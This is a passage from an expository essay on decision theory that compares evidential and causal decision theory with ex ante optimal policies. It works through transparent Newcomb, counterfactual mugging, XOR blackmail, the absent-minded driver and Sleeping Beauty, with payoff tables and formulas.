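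Local effect = P(o* | π) · [r(o*, π′) − r(o*, π)]

Frequency effect = Σ_o [P(o | π′) − P(o | π)] · r(o, π′)

Remote effect = Σ_{o ≠ o*} P(o | π) · [r(o, π′) − r(o, π)]

The local effect is the change in what the agent earns after o*. The frequency effect arises when the new response changes how often the agent makes each observation. The remote effect is the change in what the agent earns after other observations.

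An EDT agent that has seen o* compares E[R | o*, a] across acts. If the act reveals everything about the policy that is relevant to the return after o*, the difference in this expectation between two acts equals the bracketed term in the local effect. It lacks the factor P(o* | π), but that factor is the same for both acts and so cannot change which is better. EDT ignores the other two effects.

This gives a test for any observation. An observation passes if changing the agent's response to it would change neither how often the agent makes any observation nor what it earns after another one. The change in J is then the EDT margin multiplied by the probability of the observation, so the two standards favour the same response whenever that probability is above zero. A weather forecast passes because taking an umbrella when the forecast is for rain changes neither how often forecasters predict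 rain nor how wet one gets on other days. If every observation passes, the agent can maximize J by choosing the best act after each one separately.

An observation that fails the test creates a conflict only if the frequency and remote effects oppose and outweigh the local effect.

Economists call a decision-maker dynamically consistent if the course of action they judge best at one decision point is also best from the standpoint of any earlier one (Siniscalchi 2011). *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from a set of axioms. The forum post *why and why not bayesian updating* highlights one of these axioms, consequentialism. It says that an agent that has learned which set of states it is in no longer cares what its strategy would do in the other states, but a remote effect gives the agent a reason to care.

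### Two transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts M in the second box if and only if it expects that the agent, on seeing that box full, will take only that box. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the idea to Gibbard and Harper. In their version, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Greene also adapts a version by James Joyce in which a rich psychologist offers a thousand-dollar bill to someone on the way to the bank. The psychologist has already paid a million into the person's account if he predicted a refusal, and he now reveals whether he paid it.

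The agent can see a full box or an empty one, so it has four deterministic policies. The table gives J for each.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Perfect predictor | Predictor with 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The highest figure in the last column, $990,010, is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000. The $11,000 for always two-boxing is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000.

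EDT leads to the last row because once the agent has looked into the box, its act can't be further evidence about the contents. Two-boxing is then better by K whether the box is full or empty.

Suppose the agent with the best policy switches from one-boxing to two-boxing when it sees a full box. The local effect is a gain of $990, since the agent collects an extra $1,000 in the 99% of runs in which it used to see a full box. The frequency effect is a loss of $980,000, because the agent now sees a full box in 1% of runs instead of 99%. There is no remote effect. J falls by $979,010, whereas EDT's calculation includes only the $1,000 gain.

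The agent's response to an empty box affects only its payoff in that case, because the predictor does not base its forecast on that response. EDT and J agree that the agent should take both boxes there. If the predictor instead filled the box when it expected the agent to one-box on seeing it empty, EDT and J would disagree about the empty box rather than the full one. The best policy would then be to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, for an average of $990,990. An EDT agent would still average $11,000.

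If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing only when the box is full has a higher J than always two-boxing when (2q − 1)M exceeds qK, which requires q above about 0.50025. This threshold is slightly lower than the one for an opaque box, because the agent gives up the thousand only when the box is full. EDT, by contrast, recommends two-boxing at any accuracy below 100%.

Parfit's hitchhiker has a similar structure. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her once they reach town. Reaching town corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the thousand behind. *Functional Decision Theory* includes it among the problems in which its theory earns more than either CDT or EDT. The frequency effect is also the key factor in XOR blackmail, where an agent's readiness to pay changes how often it receives the blackmailer's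 letter.

An EDT agent that has not yet looked into the boxes can still get the higher average. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would accept a binding commitment to one-box on seeing the million. A deposit of $1,001, forfeited if the agent then takes both boxes, would be enough to bind it, because one-boxing would then be better by $1. Before looking, the agent expects $990,010 with the commitment and $11,000 without it.

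Greene explains the two comparisons as two experiments. In the first, the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, and people who accept the thousand always end up a thousand richer than those who refuse. In the second, the experimenter varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond, and people whose theory tells them to refuse tend to get the million. Whether EDT's answer is a mistake depends on which experiment should guide the agent.

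### What the predictor must predict

In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself instead of the response to a full box. This can make accurate prediction impossible. Consider an agent that two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and the agent two-boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and the agent one-boxes, so the forecast is wrong in both cases.

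MacDermott and colleagues point out that this difficulty does not depend on any assumption about causes. Suppose we are told only that the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent one-boxes and empty in 99% of the cases where it two-boxes. If the agent follows the policy just described, both figures are zero. Christopher Meacham avoided the problem by excluding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the agent's decision rule, which includes its response to a full box. Every policy in the table then has a well-defined return.

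### Conditioning on the impossible

Even when the predictor forecasts the response to a full box, EDT cannot score two-boxing if the forecast is never wrong. The score would be E[R | full, two-box], the average return over runs in which the box is full and the agent takes both boxes. A perfect predictor ensures that there are no such runs, so the average is zero divided by zero, and EDT has nothing to compare with the M from one-boxing.

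J does not have this problem. An agent that would two-box on seeing a full box has probability zero of seeing one, so that observation adds nothing to the sum, whatever return one assigns to it. Likewise, the first two policies in the table have the same J when the predictor is perfect, because an agent that one-boxes on a full box never sees an empty one, and its response to an empty box therefore doesn't affect J.

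A small probability of error, ε, supplies the missing runs. Agents that always two-box now see a full box with probability ε and collect M + K each time, so the conditional average is

ε(M + K) / ε = M + K

The predictor's error rate cancels, so EDT prefers two-boxing by K whether the predictor fails once in a hundred runs or once in a billion, even though J for that policy approaches $1,000 as the error rate falls.

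This repair depends on the kind of error allowed. Suppose instead that the predictor is perfect but the agent occasionally mistakes an empty box for a full one. Anyone who seems to see a full box and takes both must be mistaken and leaves with $1,000, while those who take one box get the million. EDT now recommends one-boxing, in agreement with J.

When both errors are possible, their relative size decides the matter. Let the predictor be wrong 1% of the time, and let the agent mistake an empty box for a full one with probability η. Among agents that take both boxes on seeing what looks like a full box, the share whose box is really empty is

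0.99η / (0.01 + 0.99η)

EDT switches to one-boxing when this share exceeds roughly K/M, or 0.001, which happens once η is above about one in 100,000. The usual conclusion that EDT two-boxes therefore assumes that an agent who unexpectedly sees the million would doubt the predictor's accuracy more readily than what it sees.

An agent's certainty about its own actions can cause the same problem as a perfect predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* notes that, even with an opaque box, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the agent is not certain that it will two-box. Everitt and colleagues rule out such certainty by requiring every act to have a positive probability. This makes the agent's model of itself slightly wrong if its policy is deterministic, but they accept the error because the model is used for planning.

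### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, the agent's response changes what it is likely to see. A response can also change what the agent would have received if it had seen something else. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an example. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns that the coin came up tails, and Omega asks for the money.

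| Policy | Return on heads | Return on tails | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, an EDT agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Changing the policy from refusing to paying has a local effect of −$50 on J, because the coin lands tails half the time. There is no frequency effect, because the policy doesn't change the coin's odds. The remote effect is a gain of $5,000, all from the half of cases in which the coin lands heads.

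Paying can have the higher J even if Omega is imperfect. Suppose the coin is fair and Omega forecasts the agent's response correctly with probability q, whether the agent would pay or refuse. Paying then has the higher J when (2q − 1) × $10,000 exceeds $100, which means an accuracy above 50.5%. If Omega is perfect but the coin is biased, paying is better *ex ante* as long as the probability of heads is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

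The forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls counterfactual mugging a "mixed-upside" case, because the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In an "all-upside" case, the agent itself does better, in the situation it is in, by choosing as it would have wished long before.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fits the all-upside description, since everyone who one-boxes on seeing a full box leaves with $1,000,000 and everyone who would two-box leaves with at most $1,000. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred finds a full box and leaves with $1,001,000, so one-boxing is then a gamble, though a very favourable one.

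The gain in counterfactual mugging depends on the probability of heads, so J needs a definite starting point, which a fair coin supplies. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether a certain large number is prime, and pays out if it is. An agent that has not started on the question might put the probability at 50%, so paying is better *ex ante*. After a few quick tests it might put the probability at 0.5%, so refusing is better. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the difficulty is that there is no obvious line between too much prior reasoning and too little. Requiring the agent to choose a policy before any observation does not settle how much it may work out first.

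Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently suggested a symmetrical variant that removes the dependence on the coin. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

EDT can recommend paying here, even though paying after heads has a local effect of −$50 and its $5,000 effect is remote. The agent's act after heads may be evidence about what it would have done after tails, which determines whether Omega pays it now. EDT recommends paying if doing so raises the probability that the agent would have paid after tails by more than one percentage point. An agent that knows it treats the two cases alike will therefore pay, as J recommends. An agent that already knows its response to tails gets no such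 evidence and will refuse.

### Two ways to extend EDT over time

Everitt and colleagues give a formula for the score in each of their two sequential forms of EDT. Let h be the history so far, e what the agent sees next and u(e) the reward that comes with it. The action-evidential score of taking a and then following policy π is

V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The policy-evidential score has the same form but a different probability:

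V(h, a) = Σ_e P(e | h, a, later acts match π) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

In both, V(h, a, e) is the score of continuing with π after seeing e. Both also require the policy to be time-consistent, meaning that the act planned for each history must still score highest when the agent reaches that history.

Before the agent has seen anything, the policy-evidential score is the average return given that all the agent's acts match π. Although this score looks like J, a policy-evidential agent can fail to find the *ex ante* optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues show how this can happen in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has the option to look inside the opaque box. The box is full or empty with equal probability, and the agent's act fits the contents 99% of the time, whether or not it looks.

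| Policy | Action-evidential score | Policy-evidential score |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Look, one-box only if full | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, one-box only if empty | $500,500 | $500,500 |

Looking and then one-boxing ties for the highest policy-evidential score. But the agent cannot carry out that plan, because once it has looked, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both forms of EDT. The only time-consistent way to get $990,000 is not to look, and both kinds of agent choose this.

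Both agents would pay to avoid free information. An agent that looks will two-box, so the action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 not to look, and the policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. *Functional Decision Theory* cites as an advantage of its own theory that agents who follow it never assign a negative value to information.

When both boxes are transparent, the agent cannot avoid seeing what they contain. A policy-evidential agent takes both boxes after seeing the million, just as an action-evidential agent does, and averages $11,000. In counterfactual mugging, it refuses to pay once it has seen tails, so it gives up the *ex ante* gain of $4,950. The policy-evidential agent therefore reaches the *ex ante* optimum in the looking problem only because it can decline the observation that would change its choice.

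The policy of one-boxing only if the box is full scores $500,500 in this table, but the same responses earn $990,010 against MacDermott and colleagues' predictor. The scores differ because in the looking problem the contents of the box are correlated with what the agent does, not specifically with how it would respond to a full box. The policy's act fits the contents equally well whether the box is full or empty, so following the policy is no evidence that the box is full.

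Matching a policy is also weaker evidence than having it. Everitt and colleagues' parasite problem, with numbers added, shows this. Half of all agents are infected. A doctor cures the infection for a fee of 4, an untreated infection reduces the agent's return by 10, and petting a kitten adds 1. Among agents that skip the doctor, every healthy one meets a kitten, but only 20% of infected ones do. Infected agents that meet a kitten pet it 80% of the time, and healthy ones do so 20% of the time.

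Seeing the doctor scores −4 under every method. The table shows four methods' scores for the alternative plan of skipping the doctor and not petting any kitten.

| Method | Probability of infection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the policy from outside | 50% | −5 |
| Action-evidential | 43% | −4.3 |
| Policy-evidential | 35% | −3.5 |
| Condition on having the policy | 20% | −2 |

The scores of −4.3 and −3.5 explain why only the action-evidential agent sees the doctor. Matching the plan leaves the probability of infection at 35% because an agent that meets no kitten matches the plan whether or not it would have petted one. The last row assumes that the parasite works by giving its hosts a policy of petting. On that assumption, the policy-evidential agent makes the choice with the highest J on the evidential reading. But if a trainer installed the policies, that choice would have the lowest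 average of the three, at −5. Seeing the doctor would average −4, and skipping the doctor and petting kittens would average −4.4.

Conditioning on planned acts can distort the probability of events the agent cannot affect. Suppose the probability of rain is one half, and the agent's model gives a 1% chance that the agent will stand on its head if it rains. If the policy is to stand on its head whenever it rains, the agent's acts match the policy on every dry day but on only 1% of wet days. Conditioning on a match therefore lowers the probability of rain to about 1%. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such policies are not time-consistent, because when it rains the agent will usually have something better to do.

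MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent must change two things to act as it would have committed to acting. It must choose a decision rule instead of an act, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. The policy-evidential form makes the first change only partly, because it conditions on acts that match the rule and not on the rule itself, and it does not make the second. With both changes, the score becomes E[R | π], which is J on the evidential reading. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting theory updateless EDT. An agent that follows it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the $1 million, and hands over the $100 after tails.

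## XOR blackmail: paying for good news

In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent keeps $1,000 that it would give up under the *ex ante* optimal policy. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays $1,000 even though the optimal policy is to refuse. CDT also recommends refusing, so it agrees with the optimal policy here, unlike in transparent Newcomb.

### From a scandal to termites

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described the first version, which they called evidential blackmail. An AI system that trades on the stock market hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the system's source code, can predict its responses perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher will send a message asking for $100 million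 in only two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will not pay. The researcher explains all of this in the message without revealing which case is true.

Once the message has arrived, paying has an expected value of −$100 million under EDT and refusing has one of −$150 million, so the system pays. That policy returns −$100.2 million on average, compared with −$0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

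The version with termites came later, in March 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein had written their paper, announced a "new decision problem" called XOR blackmail in *New paper* (MIRI 2017). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives the full statement. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on reading a certain letter. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. The letter tells her this rule. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. "Blackmail" is a loose term here, since the predictor makes no threat and did not put the termites there.

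### What the policy changes

Let the chance of termites be 1%, and suppose for now that the predictor is never wrong.

| Policy on reading the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$10,000 |

The policy affects when the letter comes but not the chance of termites, which is 1% either way. A payer receives the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and a refuser receives it in the 1% with them. Refusing therefore saves $1,000 when there are no termites and costs nothing extra when there are. The letter also gives a refuser a free and accurate warning of termites.

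After reading the letter, an EDT agent considers only the cases in the table where the letter is sent. She pays, because in those cases paying means she has no termites and a return of −$1,000, while refusing means she has termites and a return of −$1,000,000.

The three effects from transparent Newcomb also add up to the total effect here. Switching from refusing to paying has a local effect of +$9,990, a frequency effect of +$979,020 and a remote effect of −$990,000, for a total of −$990. The last two are so large because the absence of a letter means a sound house for a refuser but termites for a payer. They have to be considered together, since most of each is the same termite damage moving from one observation to the other.

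Before the letter comes, the owner's policy is independent of whether the house has termites. The letter depends on both, so once she has read it, each is evidence about the other. The same thing happens in any group selected on two traits. If a college admits people who are good at either sport or exams, the athletes among its students will tend to have lower marks than the other students, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population.

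This is why the tickle defence, which helped EDT with the smoking gene, does not help here. However well the owner knows her own desires, the letter still implies that she has termites if she refuses and none if she pays. Requiring a ratifiable choice does not help either, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out for cases where the correlation is perfect. An owner who already expects to pay still scores paying higher than refusing.

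*Cheating Death in Damascus* faults EDT for treating a spurious correlation as a reason to act. Under CDT, the probability of termites is the same whether the agent pays or refuses, so paying is $1,000 worse. But EDT recommends paying because it conditions on the letter as well as on the choice. An agent that conditions on its policy and not on the letter expects −$10,990 from paying and −$10,000 from refusing, so it refuses. Even an ordinary EDT agent who anticipated the letter would pay up to $990 to have her mail destroyed unread.

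### Defences of paying

The usual defence of paying assumes the letter has already arrived. In an exchange with Soares, published as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous commenter grants that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but argues that someone who has the letter and pays must be in a world without termites. This is true, because among people who receive the letter, exactly those who refuse to pay have termites.

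Soares replies by listing four possible worlds, with or without a letter and with or without termites. If the predictor is accurate, an owner who would pay on receiving the letter gets either the letter or termites, but not both, while an owner who would refuse gets both or neither. The owner's policy determines which pair of worlds is possible but doesn't change the chance of termites. A policy of paying the $1,000 only ensures that the letter never comes when the house has termites.

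The disagreement is easier to see with a group of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers. Among the payers, 990 read the letter and lose $1,000 each, while the 10 with termites get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each. Among the refusers, 10 read the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, and the other 990 lose nothing. Payers are better off by $999,000 among people who read the letter, but refusers are better off by $990 on average when everybody is counted. The first comparison leaves out the payers with termites and the refusers without them.

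The commenter could accept this count and still object that the owner already has a letter, so she cannot be in any of the cases where none came. Soares does not fully answer that objection. He recommends that she weigh worlds in which no letter came, even though she has one, and he acknowledges that she is then not updating on having received it. He also gives a causal argument that does not need this step. The owner can take the letter as given and still refuse, because paying will not remove any termites.

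The predictor does not affect the termites, even though its perfect accuracy might seem to give her a kind of control over them. No possible history contains the letter, the payment and the termites together, because the predictor withholds the letter whenever she has termites and would pay.

A comment under the forum post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues instead that losing to blackmail does not show that a decision theory is bad, because blackmail is in essence a violent attack and attackers could single out the followers of any theory. The commenter adds that people do give in to ransomware and think they are better off for it.

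Soares distinguishes problems that reward or punish agents for their decision theory from problems where only their actions matter. The termite letter is the second kind, because a CDT agent who for some reason was going to pay would get the same letters as an EDT agent.

Ransomware differs from XOR blackmail because paying may bring the files back, whereas paying in XOR blackmail prevents no damage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a separate problem of this kind, which they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and an AI system at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when nearly certain of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying prevents the damage, so both EDT and CDT recommend paying. A policy of refusing has a higher J, since the researcher would then never release the virus.

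David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports the charge, but they wanted a case without an exotic predictor. In their example, a fair coin decides whether John's captors will torture him. John sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if he will be tortured and a 10% chance if he won't. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red as well. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

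If John is someone who refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. Red is weaker evidence of torture if he is someone who pays, because he may have rigged the light himself. In a variant where one light is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice, the chance of torture for a payer who sees red is about 87%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the captors torture payers as often as refusers and payers lose an average of $1.09.

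Defenders of EDT often point out that one-boxers end up rich. Isaacs and Levinstein use the same argument against them, since people who refuse to pay do better on average in John's situation. They concede that a requirement to choose ratifiably would plausibly change what EDT recommends there, though they doubt that such requirements are sound. They also report that Arif Ahmed reserves the comparison with an ostrich for theories that would recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem wonderful, which EDT does not recommend. Even if the comparison is limited to such theories, John still loses a dollar and the homeowner still loses $1,000 by following EDT.

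Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests how the owner could follow EDT and still reason more like an agent that has not yet seen the letter. If the predictor works by simulating her, she cannot be sure that she is not the simulation.

### A less accurate predictor

Suppose the predictor still knows whether there are termites, but forecasts the owner's act correctly only with probability q, whichever act it is and whether or not she has termites. Let t be the chance of termites before the letter. Bayes' rule then gives

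P(termites | letter, pay) = t(1 − q) / [t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q]

P(termites | letter, refuse) = tq / [tq + (1 − t)(1 − q)]

EDT recommends paying when the second probability exceeds the first by more than the payment divided by the damage, which is 0.001 here. The table uses t = 1%.

| Accuracy q | EDT score, pay | EDT score, refuse | J, pay | J, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
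| 99% | −$1,102 | −$500,000 | −$10,980 | −$10,000 |
| 60% | −$7,689 | −$14,925 | −$10,598 | −$10,000 |
| 51% | −$10,612 | −$10,404 | −$10,510 | −$10,000 |
| 50% | −$11,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,500 | −$10,000 |

An EDT agent stops paying when accuracy falls below about 51.3%. Refusing has the higher J at every accuracy, because a payer loses $1,000 each time a letter comes and gets nothing in return.

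Soares says that the problem works just as well at 99% accuracy, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. The formulas confirm this. At 51% accuracy, an EDT agent pays once the damage exceeds about $1.26 million. But in the original stock-market version, the researcher asks for two thirds of the possible loss and a scandal is unlikely, so EDT recommends paying only if the researcher is right at least 99.8% of the time.

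It also matters what the predictor foresees. Suppose the owner knows that she pays with some probability x between 0 and 1, and that the predictor is a policy-sampling one. Her act then says nothing about the forecast that she did not already know. After the letter, the probability of termites is

t(1 − x) / [t(1 − x) + (1 − t)x]

whether she pays or refuses. Paying is simply $1,000 worse, and EDT recommends refusing. The same two conditions set EDT against J in Newcomb's problem, but here they bring the two into agreement.

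### Three problems and three standards

In the next table, the predictor is reliable but fallible. It predicts the agent's act or, in transparent Newcomb, how the agent would respond to a full box. The agent does not know in advance what it will choose.

| Standard | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, on seeing the million | XOR blackmail, on reading the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Pay |
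| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Refuse |
| *Ex ante* optimal policy | One-box | One-box | Refuse |

CDT differs from the other two standards in Newcomb's problem, the *ex ante* optimal policy differs in transparent Newcomb, and EDT differs in XOR blackmail. If an agent is known to follow one of the three standards, its answers to any two of the problems are enough to identify which one. Its answers to all three can also show that it follows none of them. In each problem the agent can give up $1,000 or keep it. An agent that gives it up out of habit will one-box in both Newcomb problems and pay the blackmailer, which matches no row. But an agent that always keeps the money will match the row for CDT, even if it has never considered what its acts cause.

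## When the agent may be inside the predictor's simulation

A predictor might forecast an agent's choice by running a copy of the agent and watching what it does. The copy has to see what the real agent will see, so an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is the copy or the real agent. One-boxing causes the predictor to put M in the real box if the agent is the copy, and costs the agent K if it is the real one.

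Let s be the agent's probability that it is the copy, and suppose it cares only about what the real agent receives. Under CDT, one-boxing is better when

sM > (1 − s)K

CDT recommends one-boxing, in agreement with EDT and J, when s exceeds K/(M + K), which is 1/1,001 with the usual prizes. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing is better by $499,500 at s = 1/2. A copy that cared only about its own winnings would not have this reason to one-box.

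Simulation can also change the result when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor shows the copy a full box, and fills the real box only if the copy leaves the $1,000 behind. Every agent sees a full box at least once, so seeing one does not prove that the million is there. An agent that expects to act the same way in both runs expects M from one-boxing and K from two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Unlike in the version without a simulation, taking both boxes after seeing a full one leads to losing the million.

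CDT also rejects two-boxing when the agent sees a full box. An agent that is sure it would two-box can work out that it must be the simulated copy, since the real agent would find the box empty. Two-boxing would then cost the real agent a million dollars, so the choice is not ratifiable.

### The absent-minded driver

The prizes in Newcomb's problem are so unequal that almost any value of s gives the same answer. When the prizes are closer in value, the exact probability matters, and there is more than one way to calculate it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver leaving a bar must take the second highway exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he cannot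 remember whether he has already passed one. His situation resembles that of an agent and its copy, because the same policy determines the choice at two moments that he cannot tell apart.

Let p be the probability that he continues at an exit, with a fresh random draw each time. Then

J(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected return is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. If he cannot randomize, his best plan is to continue at both exits, which gives a return of 1.

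Suppose he has made that plan and reaches an exit. If he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, exiting has an expected return of 2, so he wants to change his plan. But he has learned nothing since leaving the bar, because he already knew there that he would reach an exit.

### Halfing and thirding

The driver needs a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which of several indistinguishable moments one is in or which of several indistinguishable copies one is. The two main rules for forming such beliefs are named after answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain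 to wake either way. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of wakings follow heads.

Under thirding, the probability an agent assigns to being at a given moment is proportional to the average number of times the agent is there. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so he assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first.

Under halfing, the agent keeps the relative *ex ante* probabilities of the complete courses of events that include such a moment, and divides each one's probability equally among its moments of this kind. The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches both exits, so he assigns probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2 to being at the first. At p = 2/3, this probability is 3/5 under thirding and 2/3 under halfing.

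### Matching the beliefs to the decision theory

A CDT driver treats what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to follow the *ex ante* optimal policy of continuing with probability 2/3. Thirding then gives him probability 3/5 of being at the first exit and 2/5 of being at the second. Exiting now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, for an expected value of 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, for an expected value of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two expected values are equal, so he has no reason to change his policy, and it is ratifiable.

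This is not a coincidence. For any p, the advantage of continuing under CDT with thirding is

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p) = J′(p)/(1 + p)

where J′(p) is the rate at which J rises with p. A small increase in p affects the driver's behaviour at both exits, and the total effect on J is the sum of the effects at each, weighted by how often he gets there. Thirding uses the same weights, scaled to add up to one. At p = 2/3 both sides are zero.

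An EDT driver treats his choice of p at one exit as evidence that he makes the same choice at the other. If he uses halfing, his score for each p is J(p), because every trip reaches at least one exit, so reaching an exit doesn't rule out any trip. He too chooses 2/3. The table gives the policy that each combination of theory and belief supports.

| Decision theory | Belief | Probability of continuing | J |
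|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT | Halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

In the last row, the driver's belief about where he is changes with the p he is considering. Piccione and Rubinstein described a thirder who assumes that he will use the same p at the next exit but keeps this belief fixed while comparing values of p. The only exit probability he would not want to change is 5/9, which gives a return of about 1.19.

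Economists disagreed about what the driver can control. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that he can control only what he does at the exit where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), asking why he should assume that changing his mind is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They did not endorse either view.

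The pairing in the table holds generally when the linked decisions come from exact copies with the same information. A policy passes a decision theory's test if an agent using that theory would have no reason to change its response to any observation it might make. Every *ex ante* optimal policy passes the test for EDT with halfing, and every policy that passes that test also passes the one for CDT with thirding. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), which builds on work by Piccione and Rubinstein.

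EDT with thirding counts linked decisions twice, once in the belief and once in the act. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes two bets, due to Rachael Briggs, that exploit this. With the margin in the bets set at $1, Beauty is offered a bet before she sleeps, which wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT reasons that on tails she accepts twice and wins $12, so the second bet is worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT values the second bet at −$3.50 and refuses it.

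The choice between halfing and thirding also determines the answer in XOR blackmail if the predictor, before deciding whether to send the letter, always simulates the homeowner reading it. She reads the letter at least once in every case, so halfing leaves the chance of termites at 1%. Thirding gives extra weight to cases where she reads it twice.

| Act | EDT score with halfing | EDT score with thirding |
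|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | −$6,020 |
| Refuse | −$10,000 | −$19,802 |

If she uses halfing, her scores are the values of J and she refuses, but if she uses thirding, she pays. Simulation therefore removes the conflict between EDT and J in this problem only if she also uses halfing.

According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, the result for EDT with halfing requires that other agents have the same evidence as you exactly when they act as you do, and that you care equally about their payoffs. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a set of bets that EDT agents accept and are certain to lose money on, whether they are halfers or thirders. The bets work because an agent's choice at one waking can be evidence about what it does at another waking where its information is different but symmetric.

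Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* finds that, under CDT, thirders always maximize the *ex ante* payout in games where the payoffs from separate decisions add up, while halfers sometimes do not. The forum post objects to choosing beliefs on such grounds, because an agent unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust its beliefs about the world to suit its view of how to act.

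### Predictors that are not exact copies

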